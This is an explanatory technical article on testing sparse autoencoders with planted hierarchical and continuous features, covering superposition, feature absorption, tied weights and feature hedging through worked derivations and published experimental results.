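# Toy models with known hierarchical and continuous features for testing sparse autoencoders

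## Sparse autoencoders and tests with planted features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can interpret. Researchers hope these parts are the variables the larger network uses, but nobody has a list of those variables to check them against. One way to test an autoencoder is therefore to train it on artificial signals built from variables chosen in advance and see which ones it recovers. The most informative tests have used variables with some structure, such as one nested inside another or one that varies continuously around a circle.

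### Activations, features and superposition

When a language model reads a text, each layer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, the layer's activations. A list of $D$ numbers is a vector in a $D$-dimensional space. Much of interpretability research assumes that this vector is a sum. Each feature, say "this text is in French", has its own direction, and the activation adds up the directions of whatever features are present:

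$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength on this input (zero if the feature is absent), and $b$ is a constant offset. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. The usual supporting example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen".

A $D$-dimensional space has only $D$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $D$. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the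 two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In the smallest example of superposition, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*) store two independent features in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The positive part of $h$ gives the first feature and the negative part gives the second, unless both features are 1, in which case they cancel and both look absent. This readout recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The best linear readout recovers only half, however rare the features are. Recovering features from superposition therefore requires rare features and a nonlinear readout, and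 a sparse autoencoder relies on both.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The standard design has one hidden layer:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each hidden unit is called a latent, and the number of latents is the autoencoder's width, usually much larger than $D$. Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction $\hat a$ in proportion to its activation. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent's activation is either zero or positive. The second equation has the same form as the sum of features above, so ideally the decoder vectors are the $d_i$ and the latent activations are the $c_i$.

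Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations times a constant $\lambda$. With more latents than dimensions, there are many ways to reconstruct the same vector, and the penalty favors those that use few latents. Implementations commonly fix the decoder vectors at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer.

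What one would really like to penalise is the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0. But a count has no useful gradient, and the sum that replaces it has a side effect: it pulls every activation towards zero, including the correct ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and use a TopK autoencoder instead:

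$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and zeroes the rest, so the experimenter sets L0 directly and has no $\lambda$ to tune. A common variant, BatchTopK, keeps the $k \times B$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ inputs, which lets a complicated input use more latents than a simple one.

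Neither loss refers to features. Both assume that sparse reconstruction leads to the right features, and this assumption can fail in the limit. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could place a latent at every point of the space. It would reconstruct perfectly with maximal sparsity but reveal no structure.

### Why researchers plant the features

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model and looked for a single metric to judge whether the method was working. They tried a measure based on total information, but it did not generally track how interpretable the latents looked, so they relied instead on manual inspection, firing frequencies, reconstruction loss and toy models. They describe the toy models, where they knew the right answer, as "crucial to our early progress".

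Later benchmarks for language models added more proxies, such as whether another model can use a written description of a latent to predict when it fires. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained baseline autoencoders whose encoder or decoder vectors were frozen at random values or kept close to them. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing for named concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. The baselines are not pure noise, since their remaining parameters were trained, but if near-random directions score this well, a high score is weak evidence that the learned directions are the right ones.

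Planted data let experimenters compare a sparse autoencoder with the true features instead of relying on proxies. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a typical recipe. It draws a random direction of length 1 for each feature. For each sample, it decides which features fire using correlated random numbers, so that feature $i$ fires with a chosen probability $p_i$ and some features tend to fire together. It then switches off any feature whose parent is off, gives the remaining features random strengths, and sums their directions weighted by those strengths. The experimenter knows every direction and which features fire on every sample, and also controls which features occur together. This control makes the data useful for diagnosis, because the experimenter can change a single dependency between two features, keep everything else fixed, and see which latents change.

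A result from planted features is established only for the generator that produced the data. Applying it to a language model requires knowing how the model's own features are distributed, which nobody knows. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat planted data as a minimum test, since an autoencoder that fails when the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real network. On that view, failures are more informative than successes, but even a failure is evidence about real networks only if there is reason to think that real features share the property that caused it.

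Researchers began testing sparse autoencoders on planted features in 2022. Elhage and colleagues had planted input features to study how a network would store them. Later that year, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested whether an autoencoder with an L1 penalty could recover planted features. The researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, planted 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Some were active more often than others, and some were correlated. To the researchers' slight surprise, the autoencoder recovered them across nearly a tenfold range of the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ and at widths from one to about eight times the number of planted features. When $\lambda$ was too small, it reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the features poorly. *Sparse autoencoders find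 composed features in small toy models* reported less success with autoencoders that read the activations of small trained networks. The latents represented combinations of features regardless of the learning rate or penalty, and this largely persisted when 75% of the training inputs showed the true features one at a time.

### Nested features and continuous ones

Conjecture's features differed in frequency and correlation but lacked the further structure that concepts in language have. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls two features parent and child if the parent fires every time the child fires. For example, a feature for the word "short" never fires without the feature "starts with S", which also fires on "snake" and "sugar". The activation on "short" contains both directions, $d_{\text{S}} + d_{\text{short}}$, and the activation on "snake" contains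 $d_{\text{S}} + d_{\text{snake}}$.

The other kind of structure is a feature that takes a continuous range of values and so needs more than one direction. Number the days of the week from 0 to 6, set $\theta = 2\pi \cdot \text{day}/7$, and write

$$a = r(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v)$$

with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular. The activations lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday as it should be. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A shape of this kind is a feature manifold. The circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because one number $\theta$ fixes a point on it, and embedding dimension 2, because it needs a plane to lie in. One could ask why this is not simply two features, $u$ and $v$. The criterion that Engels and colleagues give is that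 a multi-dimensional feature is genuine if no shift and rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or into two parts that never occur together. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values, so the first split fails, and since the two coordinates are almost always both nonzero, the second fails as well.

Weekdays illustrate the idea of a continuous feature but may not actually be one. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations steadily around the weekday circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They also found that activations from natural text do not fall in the gaps between days. With planted data, the experimenter can ensure that the feature is continuous by drawing $\theta$ from the whole circle.

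Three outcomes are common when autoencoders are trained on such features. In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wider autoencoder replace one latent of a narrower one. For example, a single punctuation latent may be replaced by separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, the child's latent takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stops firing when the child is present. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that fires for all female names except Lily. In tiling, different latents cover different regions of a manifold such as a circle, so no single latent represents the whole circle.

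### Measuring recovery

The basic comparison is the cosine similarity between a latent's decoder vector $w_j$ and a planted direction $d_i$:

$$\cos(w_j, d_i) = \frac{w_j \cdot d_i}{\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between a latent and a feature is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training produces latents in no particular order, so the comparison also needs a rule for matching latents to features. Conjecture took the highest cosine for each planted feature and averaged these. This rule is simple, but it lets one latent count for two features. One-to-one matching prevents this by using an algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity, and the score is the mean cosine of the pairs. Random latents score above zero under both rules. Among 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction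 has a cosine of about a third.

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a latent's firing detects its matched feature, which cosines do not measure. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Two further measures need no answer key, and so researchers also use them on language models. One is L0, which in planted data one can compare with the true average number of active features. The other is variance explained,

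$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \mathbb{E}[a]\rVert_2^2}$$

which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that does no better than always guessing the mean.

A sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its data while recovering few of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, about 20 active at a time, and set each autoencoder's width and L0 to the correct values. When all features were equally frequent, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine above 0.8. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features on the same data, so they were recoverable. With more realistic, very uneven frequencies, all four designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. Three of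 them recovered 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent, and TopK recovered 43%.

One might still hope that perfect reconstruction would settle the matter. It does not, and three features are enough to show why. Let a parent, its child and an unrelated feature have perpendicular directions $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, each with strength 1. The parent is present on 40% of inputs, the child on a quarter of those (10% of all inputs), and the unrelated feature on 20%. The correct autoencoder has one latent per feature, with decoder vectors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. Now consider a rival with these latents:

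- The first computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$ and has decoder vector $e_1$.
- The second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sqrt2\,a_2)$ and has decoder vector $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$.
- The third computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_3)$ and has decoder vector $e_3$.

The reconstruction is exact on every input. When only the parent is present, the first latent contributes $e_1$. When the child is also present, the first latent is inactive and the second contributes $\sqrt2 \cdot (e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2 = e_1 + e_2$.

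| | Correct | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mean cosine, one-to-one matching | 1 | 0.90 |
| Recall of the parent's latent | 1 | 0.75 |

The rival's first latent has the parent's exact direction but fails to fire on a quarter of the parent's occurrences. Its second latent fires exactly when the child is present but points halfway between child and parent, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. A test therefore needs to check both direction and firing to catch both errors. The rival also has a lower training loss than the correct autoencoder for every positive $\lambda$, because both have zero reconstruction error and the rival's average sum of activations is about 0.64, compared with 0.70 for the correct one.

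## One feature nested in another: the four-feature test

In the three-feature example, absorption has a lower loss than the correct answer, but gradient descent can still settle on a different solution. Chanin and colleagues tested whether training leads to absorption in a model with four planted features. In autoencoders trained on language models, they had found latents that seemed to track a word's first letter but skipped certain words, and they suspected this happened because one feature was nested in another.

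### The set-up and the result

The model first appeared in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an October 2024 blog post. Its four features, numbered 0 to 3, are perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions, and each has strength 1 when present. Feature 0 is present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The autoencoder is the standard ReLU design with exactly four latents and an L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda = 3\times10^{-5}$. It trains on 100 million samples. The task is easy, with no superposition, noise or shortage of latents, so none of these can explain a failure.

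When the four features fire independently, the autoencoder recovers them perfectly. Each latent's encoder and decoder vectors both point along one feature.

The experimenters then changed one thing. Feature 1 could now fire only when feature 0 fired, which makes feature 0 the parent and feature 1 its child. They kept the child's overall rate at 5%, so it accompanies one in five of the parent's occurrences. The latents for features 2 and 3 still matched them perfectly, but the other two did not. The post lists these activations:

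| Features present | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Feature 2's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Feature 2 only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The autoencoder has learned the rival solution from the three-feature example. The parent's latent still has the parent's direction as its decoder vector, but its encoder vector has a negative component along the child's direction, which turns the latent off whenever the child is present. The child's latent detects only the child but outputs the sum of both features, and its activation of 1.42 is close to the length of that sum, $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

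### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that training has a reason to move in this direction. They write down a family of autoencoders that runs from the correct answer to full absorption as a number $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Call the parent's direction $f_0$ and the child's $f_1$. The two latents are then:

| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent, $z_0$ | $f_0 - \delta f_1$ | $f_0$ |
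| Child's latent, $z_1$ | $f_1$ | $f_1 + \delta f_0$ |

There are no bias terms, and the other latents handle the other features without interfering. Three kinds of input matter.

- With the parent alone, $z_0 = 1$ and $z_1 = 0$, and the output is $f_0$.
- With parent and child together, $z_0 = 1-\delta$ and $z_1 = 1$, and the output is $(1-\delta)f_0 + (f_1 + \delta f_0) = f_0 + f_1$.
- With neither, both latents are zero and so is the output.

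The reconstruction is exact in every case and for any $\delta$. If the child appeared without its parent, the output would be $f_1 + \delta f_0$, which is wrong by $\delta f_0$. The nesting guarantees that this input never occurs, and the proof relies on nesting only here.

What remains is the sparsity cost. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent is present alone. The activations add up to $2-\delta$ in the first case and to 1 in the second, so the expected sum is

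$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

The sparsity penalty falls by $p_{11}$ for each unit of $\delta$. In the four-feature model, $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, so the penalty is 0.30 for the correct answer and 0.25 for full absorption.

This argument has a gap. At $\delta = 1$ the child's decoder vector has length $\sqrt2$, but the usual rule is that decoder vectors have length 1. Another common design leaves the lengths free and multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector before penalising it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the two versions have the same solutions up to scaling. In either version, some of the reduction from 0.30 to 0.25 is an artefact of length.

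To see how much of it survives, divide the child's decoder vector by its length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ and multiply its encoder vector by the same amount. The output does not change, but the child's latent now fires at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1. The cost becomes

$$p_{10} + p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right)$$

and its slope is

$$p_{11}\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} - 1\right)$$

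The fraction is always below 1, so the slope is negative for every $\delta$ and the loss still falls all the way to full absorption.

| $\delta$ | Child's latent when both are present | Cost with the proof's weights | Cost with decoders of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.275 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.250 | 0.271 |

The true saving is therefore about 0.029, a little under three-fifths of what the proof suggests. Multiplied by the coefficient of $3\times10^{-5}$, it lowers the loss by less than one millionth. Training still achieves this saving because the reconstruction error does not counteract it.

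The code is sparsest when each combination of features has its own latent, because only one latent is then active at a time. Two features can appear in three combinations: parent alone, child alone, or both. Independent features would therefore require three latents. Nesting rules out the child appearing alone, so two latents are enough, and the autoencoder has two.

If that is right, spare latents should cause the same trouble without any nesting. In *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, chanind and Till (2024) trained an autoencoder with eight latents on four independent features, each present 20% of the time. Four latents matched the features, two died and one was a duplicate. The last represented features 0 and 1 together, and when it fired, the separate latents for those two features did not. The result of the four-feature test therefore depends on nesting and width together. The autoencoder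 recovered the independent features cleanly partly because it had no spare latent for a combination.

### Beyond one path

The $\delta$ proof covers a single path through the possible weights and assumes perpendicular features of constant strength. Dorrell derives a more general condition that any optimal set of latents must satisfy, and a parent–child pair fails it unless the two directions are the same.

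For two latents the condition works as follows. Take only the inputs on which the first latent is off, and record the activation of the second. Subtract the second latent's overall mean from each value and divide by the distance between that mean and the latent's minimum, so that an activation of zero becomes $-1$. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder vectors must lie within the range of the recorded values. The same must hold with the latents swapped. (For more than two latents, the range becomes a convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the recorded points.)

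In the four-feature model, the correct solution fails this condition. Whenever the parent's latent is off, the child's is off too, so the recorded range is the single value $-1$. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, but the two directions are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Under full absorption, the inputs on which the parent's latent is off include those on which the child's latent fires, so the range runs from $-1$ to 19, or from $-1$ to 4 with the latents swapped. The two decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.71, and $-0.71$ lies inside both ranges, so the absorbed solution meets the condition.

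The test gives a necessary condition for optimality, but not a sufficient one. Dorrell also studies an idealised problem in which the activations can take any non-negative values, not just those that a ReLU encoder can compute. Despite both caveats, the correct answer is not optimal here, because the $\delta$ path starts at that answer, uses an ordinary ReLU encoder and lowers the loss from the first step.

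Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain absorption differently in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They show that nested concepts make absorbing firing patterns available to the encoder, and they connect these patterns to partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder does not reduce the loss. On this view, absorption happens because training gets stuck at such points. This may matter in practice, but it isn't needed to explain the four-feature result, where the absorbed solution has a lower loss than the correct one. Their definition of nesting also makes the parent present exactly when at least one child is, so it excludes cases where the parent fires alone. These cases make up 80% of the parent's occurrences in the four-feature model.

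### When the parent's strength varies

A single latent can store a fixed mixture of one part parent and one part child. This mixture is always right when the strengths are constant, but usually wrong when the parent's strength varies from input to input. The experimenters tried varying the parent's strength next, but their two descriptions disagree on how much it varied. The post gives a standard deviation of 0.1, while Chanin and colleagues give a variance of 0.1, which would be a standard deviation of about 0.32.

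Both report what they call partial absorption. In the paper's version, with the child present at strength 1, the activations are:

| Parent's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.26 |

The post gives nearly the same figures for the parent's latent (0.20, 0.10 and 0) and a figure of 1.37 for the child's latent. When the parent appears at strength 1 without the child, the parent's latent fires at full strength.

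The paper's numbers closely fit the $\delta$ family with $\delta \approx 0.78$. A child's latent with a decoder vector of length 1 fires at $\sqrt{1+0.78^2} = 1.27$ and supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's latent adds the rest, which is 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child's latent supplies slightly too much. The parent's latent cannot subtract the excess because activations cannot be negative, so it stays at zero and a small error remains. Absorption stops short of $\delta = 1$ because a higher $\delta$ would reduce total activation further but overshoot more often.

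The fit also helps resolve the disagreement about the spread. If the strengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, the parent's strength falls below 0.78 in one or two per cent of its occurrences. With a standard deviation of 0.32, it would fall below 0.78 in about a quarter of them, and each of those would leave an error. The smaller spread fits the results much better, so "variance" in the paper is probably a mistake.

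Partial absorption is easy to miss. In the paper's example, the parent's latent would score almost perfectly on a test of only whether it fires, even though its activation drops by nearly four-fifths whenever the child appears.

### When the child sometimes appears alone

Strict nesting is rare outside definitions, so the experimenters loosened it. The child now occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. They trained two autoencoders, one with an L1 coefficient of $5\times10^{-3}$ and one with $2\times10^{-2}$. Even the weaker penalty is more than a hundred times the $3\times10^{-5}$ of the main set-up. These are the activations in the post:

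| Features present | Weaker penalty: parent's latent | Weaker penalty: child's latent | Stronger penalty: parent's latent | Stronger penalty: child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0 | 1.40 |
| Child only | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.70 |

Under the weaker penalty, both latents fire when they should, but the parent's latent loses about 40% of its activation when the child is present. The figures again match the $\delta$ family, now with $\delta$ near 0.39. Chanin and colleagues report slightly milder absorption, with activations of 0.67 and 1.05 when both features are present. Under the stronger penalty, absorption is complete.

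Absorption now causes reconstruction error, because the child's decoder vector contains some of the parent and so adds it to the output even when the child appears alone. For small $\delta$, this error grows with the square of $\delta$, while the saving in activation grows in proportion to $\delta$, so a little absorption always lowers the loss. How much absorption occurs depends on the size of the penalty and on how rarely the child appears without the parent. Under the stronger penalty, the child's latent has to reproduce the sum of both features by itself, so its decoder vector must point roughly midway between them. When it fires at 0.70 on the child alone, the output is about half of each feature.

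The same reasoning explains why ordinary correlation does so little damage. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a test with two features, in which the second had a 20% chance of firing when the first fired and a 10% chance when it didn't. The second feature therefore fired more often without the first than with it, and an autoencoder with two latents learned both correctly.

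Under the stronger penalty, the encoder vector of the child's latent acquired a positive component along the parent. The experimenters had no explanation for this, but it follows from the activations in their table. Before the ReLU, a latent's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so adding the parent always changes it by the same amount. The child's latent activates at 0.70 when the child is alone and at 1.40 when the parent is also present, so its encoder vector must have a component of 0.70 along the parent. The latent needs this component because its decoder vector is a mixture of parent and child, and its activation has to double when both are present. A negative bias keeps the latent inactive when the parent is alone.

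### Superposition, and a model without an L1 penalty

The first four-feature runs don't show whether absorption depends on the features being perpendicular. The post repeats the nested case with ten features in nine dimensions, pushed as far apart as possible, so that any two have a cosine of about ±0.1. Feature 0 is again the parent and fires 25% of the time. The other nine each fire 5% of the time, and feature 1 fires only when feature 0 does. The experimenters raised the L1 coefficient to $3\times10^{-2}$, which seemed necessary once the features overlapped. Absorption still occurred. The encoder vector of the parent's latent again had a hole where the child was, and the child's decoder vector again mixed the two features.

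Chanin and colleagues also tested a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. They used 12 perpendicular features, because a TopK design learns badly when $k$ is large relative to the number of latents. The parent fires with probability 0.4, the child fires with probability 0.6 when the parent is present, and the other ten each fire independently with probability 0.15. Absorption appeared clearly here too. They give $k$ as 2 in the text but as 12 in a caption. They must have meant 2, because a $k$ of 12 would hardly restrict anything with only 12 features.

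The choice of $k = 2$ favors absorption. On average, $0.4 + 0.24 + 1.5 = 2.14$ features are present, so the correct solution needs 2.14 active latents per input. Full absorption needs only 1.90, because the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present. With $k = 2$, the absorbed solution therefore fits and can reconstruct perfectly, while the correct one cannot. With $k = 3$ both would fit, and the reconstruction loss would not favor either. The experiment shows that absorption does not require an L1 penalty, but not that a TopK autoencoder absorbs when $k$ is large enough for the correct solution.

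### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In every case of absorption so far, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors point in different directions. The natural remedy is to forbid this. In a tied autoencoder each latent has a single vector, which it uses both to detect a feature and to write it into the output. The post reports that tied autoencoders recovered all the true features in the nested four-feature model, and again with ten features in nine dimensions. (Bussmann and colleagues take another route and train nested sizes of one autoencoder together.)

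Tying the encoder and decoder weights prevents the parent's latent from turning off when the child is present. If the latent uses the parent's direction, its activation is 1 whether the parent appears alone or with the child, so no bias can turn it off in only one of those cases. To turn off only when the child is present, its vector needs a negative component along the child's direction. A tied latent would then add that component to the output whenever the parent appears alone, which happens on 20% of inputs. The resulting error would be large, while the reduction in activation would be tiny.

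chanind and Till describe the effect as a bias towards perpendicular latents, since a tied autoencoder can reduce interference between two latents only by turning them away from each other. In their model with four features and eight latents, the tied version found the four features and let the spare latents die, and it did so even when one feature was the parent of two others.

Perpendicularity alone does not single out the correct pair, however. The tied vectors $(f_0+f_1)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_0-f_1)/\sqrt2$ are also perpendicular and reconstruct both kinds of input exactly. Their activations add up to $\sqrt2$ whenever the parent is present, with or without the child. For the correct pair, the average sum is $1+q$, where $q$ is the share of the parent's occurrences that include the child. The planted data have $q = 0.2$, so the correct pair has the lower average, 1.2 against 1.41. For any $q$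 above about 0.41, the mixed pair has the lower loss, though training might still settle on the correct pair. Tying therefore succeeds in the four-feature model partly because the child is uncommon.

The tied autoencoder reconstructed the four perpendicular features perfectly, but some error remained under superposition, with ten features in nine dimensions. Because the ten directions overlap, a latent whose encoder vector points along its own feature also picks up a tenth of every other feature present. An untied encoder can avoid the worst of this interference but not all of it, since the other nine directions span the nine-dimensional space and no encoder vector is perpendicular to all of them.

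Readers of the post objected that the test favored tied weights too much. Early sparse autoencoders had tied weights, and Anthropic's researchers untied them because this helped distinguish similar features. One commenter wrote that small models of this kind often have ["too much symmetry and not enough complexity for untied weights to be useful"], so tying can fix a lot of problems. Another warned that tied weights make the codes much less sparse on real models. The experimenters replied that losing sparsity may not matter if absorption produced it. They asked for a known case in which untied weights find the right features and tied weights do not, and the commenter had no specific example.

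Suppose two features $f_a$ and $f_b$ fire independently, and their directions have a cosine of 0.8. A tied latent for $f_a$ outputs 0.8 when only $f_b$ is present, and a bias that reduces this to 0 leaves an output of only 0.2 when only $f_a$ is present. An untied latent can keep $f_a$ as its decoder vector and use the encoder vector $(f_a - 0.8f_b)/0.36$, which outputs exactly 1 on $f_a$ and 0 on $f_b$. The objection is therefore sound. When all the features are perpendicular, an untied encoder's extra freedom has no legitimate use and can only produce absorption. The example also shows that a mismatch between encoder and decoder does not by itself reveal absorption, because the useful encoder vector has a negative component along another feature, just as an absorbing one does.

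When chanind and Till trained tied autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, they still found what looked like absorption. They could reproduce a similar failure with planted features by giving the tied autoencoder fewer latents than there were features.

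## Too few latents for the planted features

An autoencoder with room for a parent feature but not its children can still fail to learn the parent cleanly, even though no child latent exists to take over the parent's direction. chanind and Till trained an autoencoder with a single latent on a planted parent present on 30% of inputs, two children that each accompanied it 40% of the time, and an unrelated feature present on 20%. The latent ignored the unrelated feature but learned a mixture of the parent and both children. Its encoder and decoder vectors were nearly identical, which rules out absorption, and tying them made almost no difference.

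### One latent for a parent and its child

The smallest case uses the rates from the four-feature test. The parent is present alone on 20% of inputs and with its child on 5%. Write the parent's direction as $(1, 0)$ and the child's as $(0, 1)$, and let the autoencoder have one latent, no biases and a single vector $w$ of length 1. Its output for input $a$ is $(w \cdot a)\,w$, the closest point to $a$ on the line along $w$, so a separate encoder vector could not do better. The average reconstruction error is

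$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a\rVert^2 - w^\top M w, \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the rates at which each feature occurs, and the off-diagonal entries are the rate at which both occur together. The error is lowest when $w$ is the leading eigenvector of $M$, which is about $(0.97, 0.23)$.

| | Parent only, $w = (1, 0)$ | Best direction, $w = (0.97, 0.23)$ |
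|---|---|---|
| Error when the parent is alone | 0 | 0.05 |
| Error when both are present | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average error | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Average activation | 0.250 | 0.255 |

A latent that represents only the parent captures none of the child when the child appears. Adding a small component of the child reduces that error in proportion to the component's size. It also adds an error when the parent appears alone, but this error grows with the square of the size. Some mixing therefore always lowers the average error, however rare the child is.

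This calculation omits the sparsity penalty. Including it would slightly favor the pure parent, because the mixture has a higher average activation. But the coefficient $\lambda$ would have to exceed 2 to reverse the result, and the main four-feature test used $3\times10^{-5}$. In that test, however, the penalty caused the absorption.

The mixed latent also fires on exactly the inputs where the parent is active, so its precision and recall for the parent are both 1, and only its direction is wrong.

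### Correlation without nesting

An autoencoder with too few latents can mix correlated features into one latent because this lowers its reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature hedging in their paper *Feature Hedging*. They trained single-latent autoencoders on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and they varied how the second depended on it.

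| Relation | Rate of the second feature when the first is present | Rate when the first is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | The first feature |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | The first plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | The first plus some of the second, if the penalty is weak |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | The first minus some of the second |

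The nested row has the same rates as the worked example, which predicts a ratio of 0.24.

These autoencoders had a decoder bias, which explains the other rows. In the independent case, the bias learned the second feature at strength 0.2, its average over all inputs. Once the bias supplies the averages, the covariance matrix takes the place of $M$. Its off-diagonal entry is zero for independent features, positive for positively correlated ones and negative for negatively correlated ones, and the second feature enters the latent with the same sign. (The worked example barely changes, with a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.24.)

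A stronger sparsity penalty removed hedging only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, a positive component of the second feature makes the latent fire when that feature appears alone, which increases the penalty. The other two cases have no such extra firing to penalize, because a nested child never appears without its parent and a negative component does not make the latent fire more.

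Adding a second latent cured both kinds of ordinary correlation, even with the weak penalty. For a nested pair, a second latent replaces hedging with absorption. The two failures leave different traces:

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity pressure |
| Width | Too few latents for the features; worse in narrower autoencoders | Latents for both parent and child; worse in wider autoencoders |
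| Features affected | Any correlated features | Nested or nearly nested features |
| Parent's encoder vector | Positive component along the child | Negative component along the child |
| Parent's decoder vector | The same positive component | Clean |
| Child's decoder vector | No latent for the child | Contains the parent |

Making an autoencoder narrower to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. Because the two effects have opposite signs in the encoder row, Chanin and colleagues had the idea of balancing them in Matryoshka training.

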